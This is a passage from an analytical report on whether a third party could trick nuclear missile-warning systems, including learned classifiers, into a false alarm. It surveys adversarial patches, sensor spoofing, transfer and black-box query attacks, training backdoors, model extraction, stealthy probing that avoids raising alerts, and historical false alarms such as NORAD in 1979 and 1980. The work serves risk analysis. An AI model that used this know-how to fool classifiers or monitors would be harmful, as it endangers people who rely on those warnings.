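Spoofing from outside is also hard to sustain against a moving vehicle, according to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), because the attacker must aim precisely, match the timing of the sensor's scan and keep going without interruption. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses and mark them so that the sensor can recognise its own reflections. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), this makes it harder to inject a false object of a chosen shape.

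Radar experiments have produced false objects too. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a single rogue transmitter to make a car's radar detect another vehicle braking hard or speeding up. The false distance and speed were consistent, as they would be for a real vehicle. That consistency matters for warning systems because they follow a missile over time and can reject a track that no missile could fly.

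That attack targeted the radar itself and involved no learned classifier. If the false measurements describe a physically possible vehicle, a classifier that receives them may be right to call it a vehicle, so better classification helps little against a sufficiently faithful spoof. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, call producing such a spoof difficult because the attacker must match the radar's signal closely while compensating for clock errors and movement. They tested their method only in simulation. Other early demonstrations connected the attacker to the radar by cable, as *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) notes.

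Infrared experiments would be most relevant to satellite warning, but the infrared research that Wang and colleagues cite concerns software that detects pedestrians, as does *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026). A pedestrian and a rocket seen from orbit have little in common beyond the type of radiation they emit. False echoes in a car's radar are also weak evidence about classifiers that sort radar images of the ground, which would need separate tests.

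Attackers have also targeted vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture in ordinary words. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 attack on such models for driving. The poster experiments used much smaller, specialised detectors. A general model might detect that the supposed vehicle is a flat sheet of fabric, or it might have weaknesses of its own, and the success rates against car detectors cannot settle which.

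### Attacking a model that nobody outside has seen

*Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute the best change to the input directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A transfer attack requires neither kind of access. The attacker trains a substitute on similar data, computes an adversarial example against it, and presents that example to the real system. If the attacker can also watch how the real system reacts, they can improve the substitute.

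Transfer works because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to draw similar boundaries. Li and colleagues describe research that found transfer even between models of different types, such as a neural network and a decision tree.

Eykholt and colleagues designed a poster and a pair of stickers to hide a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attacks transferred to a different detector.

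| Attack | Where | Sign hidden from the detector they attacked | Sign hidden from the other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 86% | 86% |
| Poster | Outdoors | 73% | 40% |
| Stickers | Indoors | 85% | 59% |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 64% | 19% |

The poster kept its full effect in the laboratory but lost almost half of it outdoors, and the stickers lost more. Zhao and colleagues report higher rates of transfer to other detectors, up to 90 per cent indoors and 72 per cent outdoors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that printed patches keep their effect across models and in real scenes. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that pictures drawn to look like something else from one viewpoint fool several models in a driving simulator.

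These successes depend on abundant shared data. The two main detectors that Zhao and colleagues attacked were trained on the same public collection of photographs. Thummala and colleagues say that adversarial examples often also transfer between models trained on different data, but the attacker still needs some data of the right kind. To build a substitute for a missile-warning classifier, an attacker would need recordings of rocket launches, and of harmless events that resemble them, from sensors like those of the warned state.

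States with their own warning satellites are the most likely to have such recordings. They are often the warned state's rivals, which have the least to gain from a convincing false alarm. But there are three such powers, so one can be a third party to a war between the other two, as Russia would be if the United States fought China. A small state or a terrorist group would have much more trouble building a good substitute, unless it stole the data or the model.

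### What learning changes for an instigator

Adversarial examples matter to an instigator only if they work better than simpler methods. Hartnett and colleagues make this point about adversarial patches, noting that an attacker can also defeat a stop-sign detector by covering the sign with a sheet or knocking it over. The simplest way to create a false object is to build a decoy.

On computer-generated scenes, Wang and colleagues compared their computed poster with one that showed random noise and one that showed a plain picture of a real vehicle. These are the results for the versions of three detectors that share the same image-processing network.

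| Detector | Random noise | Picture of a real vehicle | Computed poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| BEVDet4D | 3% | 45% | 49% |
| BEVFormer | 1% | 6% | 45% |

The picture did almost as well as the computed poster against one detector, but the computed poster was seven times as successful against another. A third design, from earlier work, was not designed to resemble a road. It reached 91 per cent against BEVDet but was so garish that any driver would notice it.

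The poster's camouflage is useful to somebody who wants a car to brake for no visible reason, but it may be a disadvantage in a warning centre. An officer who looks at the raw data and sees no sign of an attack has grounds to reject the classifier's warning. A decoy can fool both the officer and the software. An adversarial example is therefore most useful against a system whose raw data people can't interpret or don't have time to examine.

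A learned classifier leaves an instigator fewer options than a hand-set threshold does. A rule based on one or two measurements accepts anything that reproduces them, however odd it is otherwise. A classifier that uses many measurements can reject a crude imitation, as Apollo's software did. Horowitz and colleagues add that systems of hand-written rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee, and an instigator would try to create such a situation.

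An event may also need much less alteration to fool a learned classifier than to satisfy a simple rule, because small changes across thousands of inputs can add up to a large effect. The same alteration may also work many times. Sutton and colleagues prove for a simple kind of classifier that a change which fools it on one input will, with high probability, fool it on others of the same class. An instigator who wants to fake hundreds of missiles might then not need hundreds of separate tricks, but a trick that fails once will probably fail everywhere.

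Another new option is to corrupt the classifier during training. Thummala and colleagues describe backdoors, in which tampering with the training makes the model behave normally until it meets a specific trigger. An attacker who planted one would not need to find the decision boundary, because they would have moved it. They would need access to the training data or the model, perhaps through a supplier, so this option suits a patient state intelligence service better than an outsider using printed patterns.

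Engineers can train a classifier on adversarial examples to help it resist them. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this helped somewhat but that there was no known solution. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with that. After a little extra training, the garish poster worked in less than 2 per cent of attempts, but the road-like posters still worked in about 20 per cent.

### From the road to the warning centre

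Distance is the most obvious difference between these experiments and missile warning. Zhao and colleagues' posters worked at up to 25 metres, and Hartnett and colleagues' failed at about 120 metres. Some American warning satellites are about 36,000 kilometres above the Earth. At that range, a sensor cannot resolve the fine patterns that a printed patch depends on. An instigator would have to alter something large or bright enough for the sensor to detect.

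Distance may also leave the classifier with fewer inputs. In the example of a score that adds up 3,072 inputs, a deliberate change was about 55 times as effective as a random one. With 36 inputs, it would be only six times as effective. A classifier that relies on a few dozen measurements of a launch would therefore give an instigator less to exploit than one that examines full pictures. Outsiders cannot tell which design a government would choose. Designers who add inputs to improve accuracy may make this kind of attack easier.

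The shortage of real examples affects both sides. A warning classifier's decision boundary may be badly placed in regions where it has seen little data, and Li and colleagues' survey shows how much harm inputs from outside the training data can do. An instigator would want to find such a region but has even less data to search with.

An instigator would also struggle to rehearse. Hartnett and colleagues filmed their patches and found that they failed, and Wang and colleagues measured theirs in more than 1,300 frames under five conditions. The instigator, however, would be attacking a secret model and could not hold a full trial without risking discovery. Tests against a substitute, or cautious probing of the real system, could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Someone who has to avoid blame for years would find a plan that has never worked outdoors unattractive.

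An instigator who has broken into the warning network faces fewer of these obstacles but has less use for adversarial examples. Hartnett and colleagues observe that an intruder who can alter a detector's images could probably do something more destructive. Thummala and colleagues say much the same about intruders who can send commands to a spacecraft. The test scenario behind the 1979 false alarm was meant to look like an attack, so it did not have to exploit a weakness in a classifier.

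Altering data would suit an intruder in one case, where they could make only small changes in transit and so had reason to choose those most likely to mislead the classifier. Hartnett and colleagues note that if one service collects images and another processes them, an attacker could change the images on the way. Warning data also travels, from satellites to ground stations and then to command centres. The experiments in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* come closest to this setting, but they used a simulated spacecraft running NASA software, and Thummala and colleagues found very little earlier research on such attacks.

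Software that combines data from several sensors could help an instigator if it relies too heavily on one of them. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, traces how a false lidar object can lead to braking. When lidar dominates the combined result, the software keeps the false object even though the cameras did not detect it. A learned classifier that combined infrared and radar data could acquire a similar bias in training without anyone intending it. It could then report an attack detected by only one type of sensor, despite a rule that two types must agree.

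The warned state can judge how serious this vulnerability is much better than any outsider, because it has the model and the sensor recordings and can search for adversarial examples directly instead of relying on random noise. A good result would still be only as reliable as the state's simulated attacks.

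## Can probing in peacetime reveal what will set off a warning system?

Probing can reveal what sets off a warning system only if the prober can see its response to each attempt. In the 1960s, American engineers could observe the response when they made false aircraft appear on Soviet-made radars, because eavesdroppers listened to the operators' reports. Researchers who probe learned classifiers get a label back from the software every time. Someone probing a nuclear warning centre from outside would usually see no response, and would not know whether the software had ignored the probe or the officers on watch had dismissed its warning.

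### Project Palladium

Around 1960 the CIA was developing a spy plane called Oxcart that it hoped would be invisible to Soviet radar. According to Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, President Eisenhower would not allow flights over the Soviet Union unless the agency could prove that the plane was invisible. Eugene Poteat, the CIA engineer who had to find out, sent aircraft to measure how much power the radars transmitted and how much sky they covered. *Quality Elint*, a 1968 CIA article, notes that precise measurements of this kind can reveal what a radar can detect and track. But Poteat could not learn from them how faint an echo the receivers would register, or how skilled the operators were.

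Project Palladium was meant to answer those questions. Poteat explained in *Engineering in the CIA* (1999) that his team transmitted false echoes that made a radar show an aircraft of whatever size, speed and height the team chose. The "real trick", he wrote, was to discover which of these false aircraft the operators had seen. The team considered several Soviet reactions that might reveal this, and found that it could listen to certain links on which the Soviets reported what they were tracking. Every operation therefore needed a CIA team to create the false aircraft and a team from the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, to listen to the Soviet reports.

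During the missile crisis of 1962, the team used a destroyer off Cuba to make a radar near Havana track a false target that looked like an American fighter about to fly over the island. A submarine in Havana Bay was to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of several sizes into the false target's path. Poteat expected the Soviets to switch on the radar that guided their anti-aircraft missiles and to report the spheres. The smallest sphere they reported would indicate the size of the smallest aircraft they could track.

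The team got its answer, but Cuban fighters also took off to intercept the ghost aircraft. The engineers kept it just ahead of them. When the eavesdroppers heard a pilot say that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the engineers switched it off. The pilot may have seen one of the balloons, or only what he expected to see, but in either case he had confirmed a false alarm that he was sent to check.

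Some probes did not need a false radar target. An American aircraft over the Sea of Japan dived 5,000 feet and climbed back to test whether one type of Soviet radar could measure height. A listening post intercepted the Soviets' report of the change, so a single try showed that the radar could.

One participant wrote these accounts decades later, so some details may be wrong. The CIA also wanted to learn how to avoid detection, whereas an instigator would want to cause it. The agency concluded that Soviet radar would detect Oxcart as soon as the plane came over the horizon. But the same method would show an instigator what the operators accepted as an aircraft.

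In August 1964 the White House wanted to know whether somebody had used such a trick on an American ship. The destroyer Maddox had reported a second attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats in the Gulf of Tonkin, but the crews had detected the boats only by radar and sonar. Poteat, who made false radar targets for a living, had only fragments of a log and could not tell whether the blips were boats, a deception or bad weather. He asked about the weather and other ships nearby, got no answers, and after an hour accepted the radar operator's word. The next morning's newspaper reported that President Johnson had authorised the bombing of North Vietnam. Poteat later learned that there had been thunderstorms and rough seas, and concluded that there were no torpedo boats that night.

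### Finding a threshold with yes-or-no answers

Suppose a warning system measures one thing on a scale of 1,000 steps and warns whenever the reading reaches a secret threshold. A prober who can see whether each probe triggers a warning can start in the middle, at 500. If the system warns, the threshold is no higher than 500, and the prober tries 250 next. If it doesn't, the prober tries 750. Each probe halves the remaining range, so ten are enough to find the threshold.

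Real systems would be harder to probe, and the number of tries grows quickly. The last column assumes one physical probe a week.

| The prober's situation | Tries needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement, every answer visible and correct | 10 | 10 weeks |
| One answer in five is wrong | 150 | 3 years |
| Only one warning in ten causes a visible reaction | about 190 | nearly 4 years |
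| Thirty measurements, flat decision boundary | 300 | 6 years |
| Six measurements, curved boundary | 1,000,000 | 19,000 years |

If one answer in five is wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is about 11 per cent. Asking each question 15 times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 96 per cent.

Hidden answers cause a different problem, because the absence of a visible reaction could mean either that the system did not warn or that it warned and nobody outside noticed. If one warning in ten causes a visible reaction, it takes 29 tries without one to be 95 per cent sure that a level does not trigger warnings. A level that does trigger them takes about ten tries on average to produce a visible reaction. The table assumes that five of the ten levels trigger warnings and five do not.

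With thirty measurements and a flat boundary, the prober needs a separate ten-step search for each measurement. When the boundary curves, the threshold for one measurement depends on all the others. In the last row, each of the other five measurements has only ten settings, and the prober runs a search for every combination of them. Combining difficulties multiplies the number of tries. With thirty measurements and one answer in five wrong, the prober would need at least 4,500 tries.

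About half the tries in the ten-step search set off a warning. A prober who wants to avoid attention can approach the threshold from below instead, but this takes longer:

| Most warnings the prober will risk | Tries needed to find the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| No limit | 10 |

This is a version of an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using only a few eggs. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) applied it to attacks on classifiers.

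### Published query counts

In a query attack, a program sends a classifier altered versions of an input, one after another, and uses the answers to find a version that the classifier mislabels. Most recent work assumes that the program receives only the final label. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that this is difficult because the label usually changes only when an input crosses the decision boundary, so queries far from the boundary all return the same answer.

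The first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably. When Debenedetti and colleagues compared later methods on a classifier of photographs, the median number of queries ranged from 328 to 9,731, depending on the method and the measure of the alteration's size. At one physical probe a week, 328 queries would take more than six years and 9,731 would take 187.

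The attackers in these tests only needed the classifier to make some mistake. An instigator needs it to label a harmless event "attack", and a specific label is much harder to get when the classifier has many labels. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a method for getting a chosen label with budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and it succeeded more often than five earlier methods at every budget. At one probe a week, though, even 500 queries would take nearly ten years. If a warning classifier has only two labels, "attack" and "no attack", the added difficulty disappears, because any mistake about a harmless event is a false alarm.

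The method starts from an example of the target category. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this helps by altering pictures toward one from the target category, and then toward an unrelated one. With ten categories, pictures altered toward the target example reached the target category 39 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those altered toward the unrelated picture. On a large collection of photographs with many more categories, the figures were 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent. A prober who already has recordings of missile launches therefore starts with an advantage. *Improving the Convergence Rate* describes using a substitute model to guide the search, which also saves queries.

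Some probers want to copy the classifier instead of fooling it once. This is now called model extraction, and Li and colleagues trace it to Lowd and Meek, who studied how an adversary could learn enough about a classifier to construct attacks on it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) discuss a study that copied commercial classifiers with perhaps ten thousand queries or more. They think copying a large neural network could take orders of magnitude more.

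These counts may overstate how many probes an instigator would need. Most query attacks look for a change too small for a person to notice, whereas an instigator can use any event that gets the right label, provided that the people on watch believe it too. A warning classifier might also use a few dozen measurements where a picture has thousands, which would reduce the number of probes. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, let their attacker use any input that got the right label. The attacker knew which features the classifier used but not how the classifier worked, and saw only whether each probe was accepted or rejected. On average across ten datasets, more than 95 per cent of the attacks got through. All of those were false negatives, however, and finding inputs that a classifier accepts as ordinary may be easier than finding inputs that it takes for a rare kind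 of attack.

A physical prober faces further difficulties. A program can submit exactly the input it has computed, but a rocket or a false echo never comes out quite as planned. Probes can also attract attention. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, the classifier put at least half of every method's queries in the category the attacker was trying to escape. In a content filter, those queries would alert the operators, and *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred of them are "plenty to alert defenders". Somebody searching along the boundary of a warning classifier would probably also land on the "attack" side about half the time, causing a false alarm with each of those tries.

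Debenedetti and colleagues designed stealthier attacks that raised between about a seventh and two-thirds as many alerts as the original attacks, but one of them needed at least 350 times as many queries that raised no alert. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) looks for the best mixture when one kind of query is more of a burden than the other. For a physical prober both kinds are expensive, because even an unnoticed probe may need a ship, an aircraft or a missile.

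Probing would also risk exposing the third state. In the earlier example, its plan was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below 0.8 per cent. If each probe had one chance in a thousand of being traced, and the penalty was the same as for the false alarm itself, eight probes alone would bring the risk to about that limit.

### Which reactions an outsider can see

Air defences react in ways an adversary can observe. Fighters take off, radars switch on or change their behaviour, and operators talk by radio. According to the National Security Archive, some American aircraft entered Soviet territory during the Cold War specifically to make the Soviets turn on radars that the United States wanted to study.

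Radars that watch for missiles and satellites can also react visibly. Poteat describes a large Soviet radar called Hen House, whose signals the CIA picked up from an island in the Baltic. It tracked American reconnaissance satellites from their first orbit. If a launch in California was delayed, the radar switched off, and it came back on at the moment of lift-off. The CIA inferred that Soviet spies were tipping off the radar's operators. The Americans learned about the radar from launches they were making anyway, without a special probe. Any state can learn from routine launches, but they don't show how a radar would react to something that resembles an attack.

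A prober can manage without seeing a classifier's output if something else reveals its decisions. *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018) models a radio that uses a learned classifier to decide when a channel is free. A jammer that could not see the classifier listened for the receiver's acknowledgements and trained its own model to predict them. In the paper's numerical example, this jammer cut successful transmissions from about 77 in every 100 time slots to 5, whereas jamming at random cut them only to 38. When the radio deliberately made a few wrong choices, the jammer's model got worse and successful transmissions recovered to about 22. The acknowledgements gave the jammer the same kind of feedback that the operators' reports gave Palladium.

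In wartime, an attacker can probe air defences many times and see many of the responses. Russia launched more than 5,000 drones at Ukraine in December 2025, by Anokhin's count, and could watch which ones drew fire. Public air-raid alerts reveal still more. In principle, Russia could therefore run thousands of physical probes a month against Ukraine's air defences, as many as the published query attacks need, although conditions vary from one drone to the next.

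Probing reveals far less about strategic nuclear warning. These systems are built to detect missile launches, which are expensive and which every major power watches. Staff resolve most alarms inside the warning centre, and the conferences that assess the rest use protected communications. Outsiders could see some reactions, such as bombers dispersing, but only after an alarm has convinced many people. To confirm that a signal would set off the system, a prober would have to push the warned state most of the way to the response that an instigator wants.

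A spy or an intruder inside the warning network might read the classifier's output directly, so the attacker would not have to guess how it had classified a probe. But an intruder with that much access may have little need to probe.

### When the system changes

In February 2023 the North American Aerospace Defense Command adjusted its radar filters, which had removed small, slow objects from operators' view. A Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Washington said the balloon was for surveillance, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. General Glen VanHerck, who then led the command, told reporters that earlier Chinese balloons had gone undetected. After the adjustment, the command began to notice more small, slow objects. On 10, 11 and 12 February, American fighters shot down three more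 objects over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. President Biden said on 16 February that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

VanHerck attributed the extra detections partly to the new settings and partly to closer attention; the radars had not become more sensitive. An object that the system ignored in January might therefore have been fired on with a missile in February. Anyone who had mapped the old settings would have had to start again, although the shootdowns were a very visible result of the new ones. The episode involved manually set filters in air defence, and nobody has shown that China was testing them.

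When engineers retrain a learned classifier on new examples, its entire boundary can move at once. Miller and colleagues point out that an attacker then has to relearn the boundary before the next retraining. If engineers retrained a warning classifier every year, an attacker who probed it once a week would get 52 tries against each version, about a sixth of the lowest published median number of tries.

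Some of what is learned from probing remains useful after the classifier is retrained. An adversarial example that only just crosses the old boundary may fail on the new one, though such examples often transfer between models trained on similar data. A decoy that closely resembles a real missile is much more likely to keep working, because every version of the classifier has to recognise real missiles. Probing is therefore most useful for finding the classifier's quirks, which retraining is also most likely to remove.

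The probes may even help the defender. If officers recognise a probe as harmless and engineers add it to the training examples, the next version of the classifier will learn to reject it. Similarly, when a person and a machine disagree about an input, Miller and colleagues see an opportunity to correct the machine.

Training on an adversary's inputs can also go wrong. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attacker sent spam full of ordinary words. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began rejecting much legitimate mail, even when the contrived messages made up only 5 per cent of the training data. Of the experiments covered here, this is the closest to using probes to cause false alarms. Miller and colleagues doubt that an attacker could realistically supply that much of the data, and say that a better-designed filter would isolate the contrived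 messages. But a warning classifier has so few real examples that a handful of misleading launches could make up a large share of them.

Palladium measured the operators' skill along with the radar, so a new crew or a higher state of alert could give a different result. Peacetime probes also don't measure the effects of a crisis, when commanders may lower the warning threshold and officers may be readier to believe an alarm.

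### When probing looks like preparation for an attack

If a prober gets inside a warning network, the warned state may also find the intrusion and misunderstand it. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explains that it can take a long time to work out whether malicious software is there to spy or to do damage. Even if the state establishes that the software can only spy, somebody could use the same weakness to attack. A state that finds an intruder in its network knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it usually cannot know whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite.

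How a state interprets an intrusion depends partly on how safe it thinks its nuclear weapons are. Acton thinks China or Russia might mistake American spying for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces and feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but if it misread an intrusion during a war as a Russian attack on its early-warning system, it might infer that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. Acton notes that American policy explicitly keeps open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

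The same reasoning probably applies to probes from outside. A state that found false echoes on its early-warning radars would have to consider that someone was practising how to blind them. But such a probe ends when the transmitter is switched off, as the Cuban ghost did, while software hidden in a network may stay there for years and be discovered during a crisis.

The intruder's software may also be discovered while the target state is in a crisis with another country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to penetrate American nuclear networks, so the United States might find one country's software while confronting another and blame its current opponent. Acton thinks the old fear that China would deliberately start a war between the superpowers was "clearly absurd", but that cyber operations make such a war plausible by accident. It would not be catalytic in the strict sense,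 because the intruder was seeking information rather than war. The danger is greatest when a prober, knowing that peacetime results go out of date, returns during a crisis to check them.

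## What else has to fail before a false warning starts a war?

An instigator who makes a sensor or a classifier falsely report a missile attack has completed only the first step toward starting a war. A different kind of sensor also has to show an attack, or officers have to proceed without that confirmation. The officers on watch and the commanders they call have to take the report seriously, and a leader has to order a launch before the reported missiles would have landed. No accidental alarm on the public record has led to a launch, but the checks that caught those accidents may be weaker against someone who has studied them.

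### A second kind of sensor

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report on two false alarms that June, describes how a real Soviet attack should have looked. Satellites would detect the heat of the launches almost at once. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and other radars would pick up land-based missiles several minutes after that.

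This delay makes deception harder. An instigator who causes a false satellite warning must also make the radars detect missiles a few minutes later, in the right places and numbers. If the radars detect nothing, that is strong evidence that the satellite warning is false.

Two satellites that watch the same area from different angles give less protection than two different kinds of sensor. According to Hayes, the 2011 American instruction rates regional warning as fully capable only where a pair of satellites covers the whole area. A second satellite would probably catch a mistake like the one in 1983, because sunlight glinting towards one satellite is unlikely to glint towards another. But both satellites measure heat, so a real source of heat could trigger a false warning from both.

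A second kind of sensor may also be missing. The instruction rates a radar or infrared system "green" once it covers 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so part of that area may have only one kind of coverage even when both systems are rated green.

### What agreement is worth

The example below shows how much a second sensor helps and how much of that benefit is lost to deception. Suppose that each of two sensors detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods without an attack. An attack comes in one of every 1,000 periods during a crisis and one of every million in peacetime. In one of every 10,000 periods without an attack, somebody spoofs both sensors at once. The table covers ten million crisis periods and ten million peacetime periods.

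| | Crisis | Peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 10,000 | 10 |
| Real attacks that both sensors report | 9,801 | 9.8 |
| Both sensors wrong by coincidence | 10 | 10 |
| Both sensors spoofed | 999 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an agreed warning is real, without spoofing | 99.9% | 49% |
| Chance that an agreed warning is real, with spoofing | 91% | 1% |

In the crisis, a warning from one sensor alone would leave an officer only about 50 per cent sure of an attack. If a second sensor also detected one, the officer's certainty would rise to 99.9 per cent, and if it detected nothing, it would fall to 1 per cent. This is why the American system requires two sensors.

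In symbols, the chance that an agreed warning is real is

*πd*² / (*πd*² + (1 − *π*)(*f*² + *s*)).

*π* is the chance of an attack as judged before any warning, *d* is the share of attacks that each sensor detects, *f* is each sensor's false-alarm rate, and *s* is the chance that somebody spoofs both sensors. The formula ignores the tiny overlap between spoofing and coincidental false alarms.

The term *f*² is correct only if the two sensors err for unrelated reasons. In that case, two error rates of one in 1,000 multiply to one in a million. This is a reasonable assumption for natural errors, since solar glare that misleads a satellite has no effect on a radar. But an instigator causes both errors at the same moment. In the example, instigators cause simultaneous false warnings a hundred times as often as chance does.

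More accurate sensors would not fix this. If each sensor made a tenth as many mistakes, the ten coincidences in the crisis column would almost disappear, but the 999 deceptions would remain and certainty would still be 91 per cent. A third sensor would help a great deal if the instigator had to fool it separately, but hardly at all if the same trick fooled all three. Once deception is the main cause of false agreement, matching warnings show only that an attack or a deception is under way, and the leader has to judge which is more likely. In the crisis an attack is ten times as likely as a deception, which gives the 91 per cent.

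The example also shows why an instigator would wait for a crisis. The same deception leaves the warned state 91 per cent sure of an attack in the crisis but only 1 per cent sure in peacetime. In the earlier example based on Schelling's argument about urgency, a government with vulnerable missiles would strike once it was 60 per cent sure, so the deception would provoke a strike only in the crisis.

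A government that expects instigators to prefer to act during crises can allow for this when it judges a warning. If it thinks spoofing and attack each have a one in 1,000 chance during a crisis, a warning from both sensors leaves it only 49 per cent sure that the attack is real. An instigator is therefore most likely to succeed against leaders who have never considered that both sensors might be spoofed.

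Nobody knows the chance of spoofing, and one in 10,000 may be far too high. If a period is a day, that rate would mean a deception about every 27 years, but none has come to light since missile warning began around 1960. If the chance were one in a million, an agreed warning in the crisis would be 99.8 per cent reliable, and the possibility of deception would hardly matter. The argument for worrying about spoofing therefore depends on its being fairly likely compared with a real attack.

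An instigator may also be able to raise *π* directly. The American instruction defines strategic warning as notice, minutes or days ahead and probably from intelligence sources, that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. A forged intelligence report that a rival was preparing to strike could raise a government's estimate before any sensor gave a warning. This would move the government from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

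### The officers on watch

People handle a warning before it reaches any conference. In the American regional system, an operator has to take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing a button twice. Hayes notes that in a crisis or a war the site commander may reduce this to one action. This rule guards against slips but does little against deception, because an operator who believes a false signal will press the button twice. An operator who does release a false report must cancel it immediately, and a station that keeps producing them can switch off its own transmissions.

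An operator is a useful check only if they judge the evidence separately from the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with the machine instead. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulation experiments, including work by Linda Skitka and her co-authors, in which participants had automated aids that were very good but not perfect. Participants missed problems the aid did not point out, and they followed the aid when their training suggested the aircraft might be in danger.

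Suppose an officer who examines the raw data catches nine false alarms in ten. If the officer accepts the classifier's warning without examining the data half the time, the share caught falls to 45 per cent. An inspector checking the procedures might notice no change, because the officer is still there and still has the authority to object.

The clearest military example of too much trust in automation comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

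People also often trust algorithms too little. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after watching the algorithm do better, and lost confidence faster in a machine that made a mistake than in a person who did. Operators will probably become sceptical of a warning system that gives many false alarms and trust one that is almost never wrong. A better classifier might therefore produce fewer false alarms but make operators more likely to believe the ones that remain, including any that an instigator caused.

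It is hard to say which tendency would be stronger in a nuclear warning centre. The people in the simulators were not missile-warning officers, who have only experienced alarms that turned out to be false and so should be sceptical in peacetime. The Patriot crews were fighting a war, when the next radar contact might well be a missile.

Expectation can produce the same result with little help from a machine. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the aircraft as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking American ships. According to Janes, the carrier group had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier, and its ships and aircraft had just spent several hours defending themselves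 against real missiles and drones. Officers who received a false warning during a real attack would be in a similar state of mind.

### Alarms that reached a conference

When officers cannot dismiss a warning themselves, they call a conference. The American system had three levels of conference in 1980, and Hart and Goldwater report how many were held at each level.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
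|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, which includes the president | 0 | 0 |

In eighteen months, duty officers examined 147 possible threats, and only four events led to a threat assessment conference. Two of the four involved real objects. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launch, and in March 1980 one of four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise seemed to threaten an unusual area. The other two events involved no missiles.

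On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live warning screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war took off without the president. Software that was testing NORAD's computers had somehow passed its simulated attack into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Press reports wrongly said that somebody had loaded the wrong tape.

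The real sensors were detecting no launches, which exposed the error. It is uncertain how quickly this happened. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites an American diplomatic account that put the time at less than six minutes. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

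The two accounts are hard to reconcile. American diplomats were trying to reassure allies, so they had a reason to make the incident sound brief, and one of their cables misstated why the fighters had taken off. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of error almost from the start. If the headline is right, the false picture lasted for most of the ten minutes that Bruce Blair estimated a president would have.

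NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but did not get the money. *NORAD’s Missile Warning System*, a report by the government's auditors at GAO, went further, blaming poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the job.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a single faulty circuit that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines, and these normally showed zero incoming missiles. On 3 June the circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2.26 in the morning the Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

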